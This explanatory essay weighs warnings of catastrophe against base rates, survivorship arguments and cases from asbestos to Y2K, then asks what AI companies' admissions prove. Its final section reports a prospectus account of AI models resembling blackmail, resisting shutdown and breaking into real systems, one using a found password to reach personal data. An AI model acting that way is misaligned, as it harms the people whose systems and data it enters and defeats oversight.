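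On those assumptions, scientists gave 12 of the 18 true warnings (67%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%). The likelihood ratio for a scientific source is 67% divided by 23%, or about 2.9. Multiplying the starting odds by 2.9 gives 4 to 1, so the engineers' warning has an 80% chance of being true. If a citizens' group had given the same warning, the ratio would have been 33% divided by 77%, or 0.43, and the warning would have had a 37.5% chance of being true.

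The ratio depends on what share of the warnings came from scientists. If scientists were right exactly twice as often as other sources, the ratio would be about 4.9 if they had given a third of the warnings and about 1.7 if they had given two thirds. All these values favour the engineers, but none is large enough to settle the matter without a look at the study itself.

The starting odds matter at least as much. Someone who thinks only one in ten comparable warnings is true starts at odds of 1 to 9. The same ratio of 2.9 then gives the engineers' warning a 24% chance of being true, which is lower than the 37.5% for a citizens' group when the starting point is Mazur's base rate. Two people who trust scientists equally can still disagree about the warning because they have different past warnings in mind.

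It would be a mistake to keep multiplying for every other sign. For example, warnings about AI come at the same time as many others about AI, which on Mazur's evidence counts slightly against them. But if advocates tend to speak up during a scare and scientists publish at any time, the number of warnings and their source are partly the same evidence, and counting both would exaggerate the effect. Mazur's figures also don't cover companies that warn about their own products.

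### Choosing what to compare with

Every base rate depends on the comparison class, the set of past cases treated as similar. A warning that AI could wipe out humanity can be classed as a warning about a new technology, a warning that some leading scientists support, or a prediction of the end of the world. More than half of the warnings Mazur studied were true, while no prediction of the end of the world has come true. Each side can get the rate it wants by choosing which cases to count. Sceptics tend to mention old fears about bicycles and electricity, and people who worry about AI tend to mention nuclear weapons.

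A closer comparison for AI is the fear of "grey goo" in the early 2000s. Some people worried that microscopic machines would copy themselves out of control, and a few called for a single international body to control the technology. Engineers never came close to building such machines. As with AI, people feared a runaway technology that did not yet exist, and the case should lower confidence in warnings of that type. But it is only one case, and the comparison has weakened as AI systems have grown more capable.

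Choosing the criteria before looking at how the cases turned out can reduce the bias. They should be features that plausibly affect whether a warning is true, such as whether the technology already existed, whether the warning described how the harm would happen, whether people who worked on the technology shared the concern, and whether the argument could have survived a careful check at the time. Nobody seems to have published a list of past warnings of catastrophe sorted in this way. Until someone does, it is sensible to try two or three classes of warnings and see whether the conclusion changes.

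Mazur's cases are a reasonable starting point for many warnings about self-driving cars, because the harm is injury to a person, many people are exposed to it, and investigators can count the results. But a chemical stays the same, whereas a company can change a car's software overnight, so a true warning about a car could be out of date a month later. The base rate also matters less here, because robotaxis produce a great deal of direct evidence, and even a modest amount can outweigh the starting odds.

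If every comparable extinction warning has been false so far, the observed rate is zero, but the next one could still be true. A standard way to estimate that chance is the rule of succession, which adds one to the number of true warnings and two to the total, then divides the first by the second. If 20 warnings have all been false, the estimated chance that the next is true is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. After 200 false warnings, it is 0.5%. The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before the count, and that the next warning is just like the earlier ones. Neither assumption is safe for AI, but the calculation shows that the estimate depends mainly on how many past warnings someone chooses to include.

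### Extinction warnings and the survivorship problem

A list of past warnings about human extinction can only contain warnings that didn't come true, because otherwise nobody would be alive to read it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much this survivorship problem matters.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that the past looks safer than it was because only survivors can look back on it. Its simplest example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of surviving. Among 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption and 50 would have one, with people surviving on five of those. Of the 55 planets that still have people, five, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors would therefore see a frequency 5.5 times lower than the true one. The error is larger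 for deadlier events. For events certain to kill everyone, the paper concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to get around the problem by using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

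Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such correction is needed, mainly because survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of annihilation was either 1% or 10% per century. Humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries at the lower rate, but only about a 0.003% chance at the higher one. Lasting that long therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14,000. We couldn't have observed the alternative, but Thomas thinks this makes no difference. He imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would exist whatever had happened here. The Martian can treat our survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts, so they should draw the same conclusion.

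Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5 but says it answers a different question. People who already know that the chance of an eruption is 50% should expect survivors to see a frequency of about 1 in 11. That does not mean people who see 1 in 11 should infer a chance of 50%. With eruptions that frequent and that deadly, a planet's chance of lasting 100 periods would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Survivors with a long record that shows 1 in 11 therefore almost certainly live on a planet where the true chance is close to 1 in 11. The low odds of surviving frequent eruptions cancel out the bias in what survivors see, so the record is a fair guide.

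The disagreement is over whether our survival is evidence about how high the risk of annihilation has been. Thomas compares two studies of a diet. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about whether their diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Ćirković and his co-authors treat humanity like the first group, while Thomas treats it more like the second. Thomas seems to have the better argument where the record is long, because a high rate of annihilation would have made our survival over that time very unlikely.

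This helps sceptics about AI less than it might appear to. A long record is evidence about dangers that were present throughout it, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but advanced AI was not. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes a similar distinction in analysing deaths in war. It ignores survivorship before 1960, when a war affecting all of humanity was very unlikely, but notes that nuclear and other weapons have since made the risk considerably higher. Even a fairly high risk can easily go unrealised for a few decades. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% every year, humanity would have a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

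Both sides of the dispute accept this limitation. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural disasters and say that deep history is generally of little use for estimating man-made risks. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in a billion years excludes disasters that only become possible with new technology. Thomas writes that "we don't have much to go on" when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

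Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for extinction warnings from history, because the record contains many warnings about dangers that weren't real and no extinctions to compare them with. Smaller disasters can provide some of the missing evidence, since people survive to record who predicted them. People can also check the separate steps of a warning, such as AI agents breaking into computers that nobody told them to attack.

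## Why some true warnings were ignored and some false ones believed

Counts of past warnings give a starting probability, but they don't explain why people misjudged some of them. Britain took a century to ban asbestos after a clear warning. In 1976 the US government had a plan to vaccinate the whole country about two weeks after an expert meeting, and the epidemic never came. The strength of the evidence explains only part of the difference.

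### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Doctors had linked cases of lung damage to the patients' jobs, and a government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Nobody refuted her report, but Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored it and two similar ones by women inspectors in 1909 and 1910, although politicians and policymakers received the volumes that contained them.

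In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked this by tracing the other nine. Murray also said he had heard that factories were now taking more care over dust, and that the disease was therefore less likely in future. The inquiry left asbestos out of its list of causes of industrial disease. Insurers acted sooner than the government, and by 1918 companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

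The first health study of asbestos workers, published in 1930, covered 363 people. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66% among those who had worked in the industry for 20 years or more, and nobody who had worked in it for less than four years had the disease. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. According to *Too little too late*, a history of those rules, scholars broadly agree that regulation came long after people understood the hazards.

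Experts were even slower to recognize the cancers. According to The Independent, doctors reported lung cancers caused by asbestos in the mid-1930s and found them common ten years later, but experts did not consider the link proved until 1955. Britain's full ban on asbestos took effect in 1999. Gee and Greenberg estimate that asbestos cancers will kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over 35 years. They cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 victims in the Netherlands.

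Deane's evidence in 1898 justified better ventilation and a count of how many workers died. It did not justify a ban, because she did not know that asbestos causes cancer, and asbestos was useful for preventing fires. Gee and Greenberg think long-term surveys were possible then, though Deane doubted that inspectors had enough time to collect reliable death rates.

The long delay before people fell ill made the danger of asbestos easy to deny. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so the people dying in any given year had breathed the dirtier air of earlier decades. A company could say that its factories were much cleaner now, and for another 20 years or more nobody could prove that the new levels were dangerous. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about healthy retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners'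 party. This evidence left out the colleagues who had died, which is the same survivorship problem that arises with extinction, except that here somebody could have counted the dead.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from "knocking", or igniting fuel too early. In 1922 the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. Asked about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe such replies as part of a common pattern in which companies treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

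By 1925 at least eleven workers at three plants had died of lead poisoning, some after hallucinations. The lead additive in petrol was undeniably poisonous in a factory, but people disputed whether small amounts in the street would harm the public. At a government conference that May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

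Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. But if lead harms people slowly, 27 months without obvious cases would be about as likely as if it were harmless, so the lack of cases should not have reassured anyone. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week before making this argument, he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared such restrictions would hold back progress.

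A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to continue the research. That conclusion was defensible given the thin evidence. The worse failure was that the Public Health Service never did the research. For 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that as leaded petrol became more profitable, industry financed scientists who were willing to support it. The most influential of them, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive. Although these workers breathed the air of the same plant, he concluded that lead in the body was natural and fairly harmless.

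There was also an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel to other engineers. Alcohol was expensive, and once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed.

At the peak in the 1970s, American cars released at least 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. The Nation (2000) estimates that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Lead can permanently damage a child's attention and ability to learn. As the United States phased out leaded petrol, blood tests provided the missing comparison between lead in fuel and lead in people. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that from 1976 average levels of lead in Americans' blood fell closely in line with its use in fuel.

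### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers later used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry and had not measured any loss of ozone. They reasoned that CFCs don't break down in the lower air, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, and each chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

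Manufacturers objected that Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs was only a theory, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. This was fairly easy because cheap substitutes existed. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. Then in 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger but had not predicted this "hole", its most dramatic form.

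Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole. It required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and allowed them to tighten the limits as the evidence improved, which they soon did.

This success came late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes CFCs among its examples of delay and predicts thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years. CFCs last for decades in the air, so by the time anyone measured the damage, much of it was unavoidable. But governments found it easier to act on CFCs than on asbestos, because the ozone hole was dramatic evidence that anyone could understand and the few companies that made most CFCs could expect to sell the replacements.

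### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 thirteen soldiers at Fort Dix, a US army camp, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that caused the pandemic of 1918, and one died. Tests suggested the virus had infected up to 500 men. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it, and leading experts believed a new strain like this always led to a pandemic. But health officials around the world found no spread outside the camp. Neustadt and Fineberg learned from interviews for *The Swine Flu Affair* that most of the government's advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a figure at the decisive meeting on 10 March.

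Even these modest odds could justify buying vaccine. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, while Congress committed $135 million to the vaccination programme. If the vaccine worked perfectly and harmed nobody, the programme would have been worth the money as long as the probability of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%. Most of the advisers' range lies above that figure.

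The weaker decision was to start vaccinating people without waiting for a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, an adviser from the University of Washington, wanted to consider stockpiling the vaccine. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies, and he asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead. The chairman, David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, did not take up the question.

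Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because of its lead time, the time a precaution needs before it works. A flu shot takes two weeks to protect someone, while flu makes people ill within days and air travellers can spread it across the country. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, add that manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise the eggs for the vaccine. That was a good reason to make the vaccine immediately, but not to start injecting it. Fear of blame also played a part. One health official recalled that he or a colleague had told Sencer what people would say if there were deaths: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

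Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. Doctors then noticed an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among those vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The epidemic never came, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

Sencer and Millar argue that protection against flu would have far outweighed this small risk if the virus had spread. That is probably true, but it also supports Alexander, because with a stockpile, people would have faced the side effect only if the flu had come. Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

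The World Health Organization recommended waiting. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that it did so because its members could produce only limited amounts of vaccine, so the organization deserves less credit for foresight than the outcome suggests.

### Grey goo and recombinant DNA

The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger known as grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a microscopic machine of about a billion atoms that builds a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce nearly 69 billion machines. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of material first.

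The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a machine that nobody knew how to build. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such a machine could never work because its "fingers" would be too thick and sticky to place single atoms. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged scientists in 2000 to give up such research. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-copying machines were possible in the foreseeable future, and considered ordinary nanoparticles a more pressing concern. The same year Drexler himself argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

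No government banned the research, so the main harm was the attention the warning took up. Smalley did not prove that such machines would always be impossible. But the demand to stop the research was premature, because there was nothing yet to test and no sign that the danger was close.

Biologists in 1974 also worried about something that copies itself, but theirs already existed. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into a relative of human gut bacteria. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, but in July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

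About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and, in many cases, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines based on this approach in 1976. Tests then suggested that the danger was smaller than feared, and within a few years the agency began to relax the guidelines. The rules delayed some research and made it more expensive, but most of the field kept going.

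Relaxing the rules gradually also helped show whether they had been preventing a disaster. Laboratories repeated the same kinds of experiment with fewer precautions, and no epidemic followed. That counts against the original fear about those experiments, but it doesn't show that every organism someone might engineer later would be safe.

### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored a year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat "00" as 1900. The defect was real, but people still dispute how much damage it would have done if fewer organisations had fixed it. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2004) puts the cost of the worldwide effort at up to $500 billion. When the date came, very little failed. Bruce McConnell, who led an international centre that coordinated the work, said in a report by USINFO (2000) that the efforts of millions of people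 had "averted that crisis". Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted.

If a country prepared heavily and then had a quiet New Year, the warning may have prevented a disaster or may have been a false alarm. A warning can prevent a disaster only where people act on it, so comparing places that prepared a lot with otherwise similar places that prepared little can show which happened. If the preparations prevented a disaster, the places that prepared little should have suffered one.

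Several places nearly provided this comparison. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. Quiggin reports that Eastern Europe did almost nothing and that many small American firms were not ready either. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reports that a US Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. No such breakdowns disrupted the wider world. Yet the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted".

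In defense of the Y2K spending, Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment could hide small faults, but hardly a national power cut. Rankin, also defending the spending, writes in *Rankin On Thursday* that The Gambia did have major problems and that one example is enough to prove the bug existed. One example does prove that, but the dispute is about how large the danger was.

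The better reply is that countries unprepared for Y2K had less to lose. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping with failures. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the bug came from old software.

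How much the comparison shows depends on this disagreement. Suppose someone thinks the danger was equally likely to be real or exaggerated. They also think that at least one unprepared country would have had a visible breakdown with 90% probability if the danger was real, and 5% if it was exaggerated. If no breakdown occurred, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.1, and the probability that the danger was real falls from 50% to just under 10%. But if these countries depended so little on computers that even a real danger had only a 50% chance of causing a visible breakdown, the probability falls only to about 34%.

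Unprepared countries may also have benefited from repairs made elsewhere. An Italian bank running American software could receive the corrected version without doing much itself. Quiggin replies that this conflicts with the claim that every organisation had to check vast numbers of its own devices. If he is right, the software makers' repairs may have been essential while much of the local checking was unnecessary. The comparison between countries therefore casts more doubt on the last few hundred billion dollars of spending than on the first few hundred billion.

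Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Consultants had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began using dates in 2000, but no critical failures had been reported. He inferred that there would be none in 2000 either. This was a reasonable forecast, but organisations had already repaired many systems by then, so it is better evidence of the value of further work than of the value of the whole effort. Quiggin had also published sceptical articles before 2000, so he was partly judging his own prediction.

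His alternative, "fix on failure", was to prepare the few critical systems in advance and repair the others only if they failed. Over 70% of companies surveyed had date-related faults before 2000, and the public noticed almost none of them, which suggests the approach would have worked for most systems. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Congressman Stephen Horn defends the $8 billion that federal agencies spent on the grounds that private companies had also spent heavily and their boards would not have allowed waste. But boards had reasons to overspend, because a manager who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and could face blame or a lawsuit after any failure.

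On balance, the claim that computers needed repair was true, but by late 1999 predictions of a general breakdown look alarmist. The swine flu warning is easier to judge because most of the world did not vaccinate and about four in five Americans never had the injection. There was no epidemic among these unvaccinated people, so we cannot credit the vaccination programme with preventing one.

We can't make such a comparison for the ozone layer, because countries everywhere phased out CFCs. Anyone who now calls the ozone warning a false alarm has to explain away the measured loss of ozone and the chemistry that links it to chlorine. When every place has taken the same precaution, there is no unprepared group to compare against, and the best substitute is evidence about the steps leading to the harm.

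### Proof, delay and cheap precautions

The table compares the conditions under which people had to decide.

| Case | Who had to prove their point | When harm would show | A more limited step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | People who warned | After 10 to 40 years | Ventilate factories and record deaths |
| Leaded petrol | People who warned | Gradually, over years | Study the public's exposure before wider sale |
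| CFCs | People who warned, though governments acted before full proof | Over decades | Replace CFCs in spray cans |
| Swine flu | People who doubted | Probably the next winter | Stockpile the vaccine |
| Grey goo | People who warned | Unknown | Wait for evidence that the machines are possible |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers who wanted to go ahead | Unknown | Allow experiments in secure laboratories |
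| Year 2000 bug | People who doubted | Mostly around a known date | Repair critical systems first |

The burden of proof seems to explain fairly well whether people wrongly ignored a warning or wrongly believed one, though seven famous cases cannot establish a general law. Inspectors had to prove that asbestos killed people, while the companies held many of the records. With swine flu and the Year 2000 bug, sceptics had to prove that nothing would go wrong, which nobody could do in advance. In each case the burden fell on the side whose success would have been awkward for the people in charge. Ethyl would have lost money immediately if the government had banned its product, while the damage to children would take decades to prove. Sencer could expect blame within months if he held back a vaccine and people died.

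Delay makes warnings harder to judge, because the absence of harm is evidence of safety only once the harm has had time to appear. Delay may also distort public memory. Americans knew within a year that the swine flu epidemic feared in 1976 had not come, and critics called the vaccination programme a fiasco. There was no similar moment when people could see that a government had failed to act on asbestos. People who judge new warnings by past failures will therefore tend to remember false alarms better than slow disasters.

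The limited steps received less attention than they deserved, partly because people described the choice as all or nothing. Howard asked in 1925, "shall we give this thing up entirely?" Sencer described the situation as "go or no go" in a 1976 memo. Yet the government could have allowed limited sales of leaded petrol while it studied the effects, and it could have made the flu vaccine without injecting it. A cheap step that people can reverse, such as stockpiling vaccine, is especially useful when they don't yet know who is right. But the hazard itself may be hard or impossible to reverse. A government cannot recover asbestos fibres from people's lungs or quickly remove CFCs from the air.

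## Weighing who gives the warning, and what company admissions prove

The companies that sold asbestos and leaded petrol played down the danger for decades. Several leading AI companies, by contrast, warn the public about their own products. People who share the worry often treat these warnings almost as confessions. How much the warnings prove depends on what the companies stand to gain or lose by giving them.

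### What the companies have said

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of professors and engineers also signed it. The statement includes no probability or date, and signing it did not commit anyone to any action.

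The same three men went further on 12 September 2026. Amodei published an essay that morning asking the industry to slow down, but said this did not mean halting training. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at lunchtime and Hassabis in the evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts nine hours from the essay to the last endorsement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly.

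On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In the most quoted sentence, Anthropic reports concerns, "raised both within our organization and by other researchers", that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. The line under the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) omits the condition about safeguards and doesn't mention that Anthropic was reporting concerns. It has Anthropic saying that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity".

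In the prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages list risks to investors, and most of these risks are much more ordinary than extinction. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, mentions the loss of key staff, a shortage of computing power, local opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

Some less famous passages are more concrete. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence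 that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them.

### Why an admission can be evidence

If a fishmonger tells a customer that today's cod isn't fresh, the customer should believe it, because the fishmonger loses a sale by saying so. American courts use the same reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that they would normally exclude as hearsay. One condition is that the statement was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. But the customer should be warier if there is a more expensive fish next to the cod, because the fishmonger may be trying to sell that instead.

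People who admit a danger against their own interest probably believe it is real, and their belief is evidence of the danger if they are in a position to know. Staff at AI companies are in a good position to know what their systems do today, since they test models that nobody outside has seen. They have no comparable advantage in predicting how governments will react or what systems will be like in ten years, so their admissions are better evidence about break-ins than about extinction.

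Most of the dispute is about the first step, because critics have suggested several ways a warning could benefit the company that gives it.

### Does danger sell?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such highly valued companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. He thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

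Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for a related habit among outside critics. They take a company's boasts about its product at face value and turn them into warnings, which spreads the boasts further. Such warnings are less useful as a check on the company because they rely on its own claims. For example, a campaigner who says that AI will soon outthink everyone because Altman says so adds nothing to what Altman said.

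The objection that companies' warnings are advertising is strong against vague warnings. The claim that a product may become powerful enough to threaten humanity is frightening, but it also flatters the product. An admission that the product broke into a stranger's computer sounds less dramatic, but it is harder to explain as advertising. A bank choosing an AI system to handle its accounts would like a powerful one, but not one that finds passwords and uses them.

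Serazio's own research also suggests some limits. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If danger were the best way to sell AI to the public, the companies would presumably have tried it there. He could answer that the warnings are for investors, who care more about power than about help with emails, but then Anthropic's prospectus should have been the most alarming document of all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was playing the danger down "quite a lot".

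The prospectus is milder than what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believed that could have written much more strongly than "concerns have been raised". Either Amodei exaggerates in public or the company's lawyers softened the message for investors. The second seems more likely, given how lawyers write, but neither explanation makes the prospectus a frank statement of what the company believes.

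Anthropic gets some benefit from its reputation for caution. Ortutay notes that it courts business customers by emphasising safety, and Amodei is open about the advantages. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so rivals copy them. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both accounts can be true, but a company whose strategy is to benefit commercially from safety cannot present every warning as a sacrifice.

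### Would regulation shut out rivals?

Ng charges that large companies stoke fear to get rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to control it. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said something similar about Amodei's September essay, calling it a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power "with Anthropic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Antitrust law exists partly because rivals tend to profit when they agree to compete less hard.

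The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and Karpf thinks all the proposals would benefit the company. He also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Two days after the essay, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the share sale was still likely that year.

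Anthropic's lobbying partly supports this. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company publicly opposed one Californian safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a far weaker one. In October 2026 it was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk of it killing more than 50 people, a high threshold given how worried the company is about catastrophe.

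Anthropic replies, in passages of the prospectus that Lansing quotes, that the rules it wants "would apply to us" and could slow its growth, even relative to competitors. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because a rule that costs a large company money can still help it by ruining a small one. Whether that happens depends on which models the rule covers. A testing requirement for only the few most expensive models burdens the leaders and leaves start-ups alone, while one that covers every model would have roughly the effect Ng fears.

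David Sacks, the investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The results are mixed. Both companies had already paused some training that summer. Altman also put off OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do, though companies delay share sales for many reasons. Anthropic let in outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down further unless the whole industry does.

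A company's refusal to slow down unilaterally proves less than Sacks suggests. A cynical company would refuse, but so would a frightened one that expected a more careless rival to overtake it. Refusing the dare therefore doesn't prove that a company is cynical, though accepting it could show that the company isn't.

The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to distrust the companies' advice on which law to pass, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, because a company that had found a real hazard would also prefer the remedy that suited it best.

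### Did the lawyers write it?

Investors can sue an American company if its prospectus leaves out an important fact. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of and rarely have reason to delete one that might be exaggerated. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

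The length of the list therefore shows very little. Anthropic used 69,800 words, compared with Meta's 15,600 when it first sold shares. But the chart that Mills reproduces also includes Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, with 50,400 words, and hardly anyone thinks quantum computers are an imminent threat to human survival.

The fact that Anthropic mentioned existential risk at all is more telling. Mills calls it the first company in modern history to go to such extremes, so this is not standard prospectus wording. But Amodei and his staff had talked about extinction in public for years. If the prospectus had left the risk out, an investor who lost money after an AI disaster could have asked why shareholders weren't warned too. The lawyers therefore almost had to include it, and the prospectus repeats the earlier warnings more than it confirms them.

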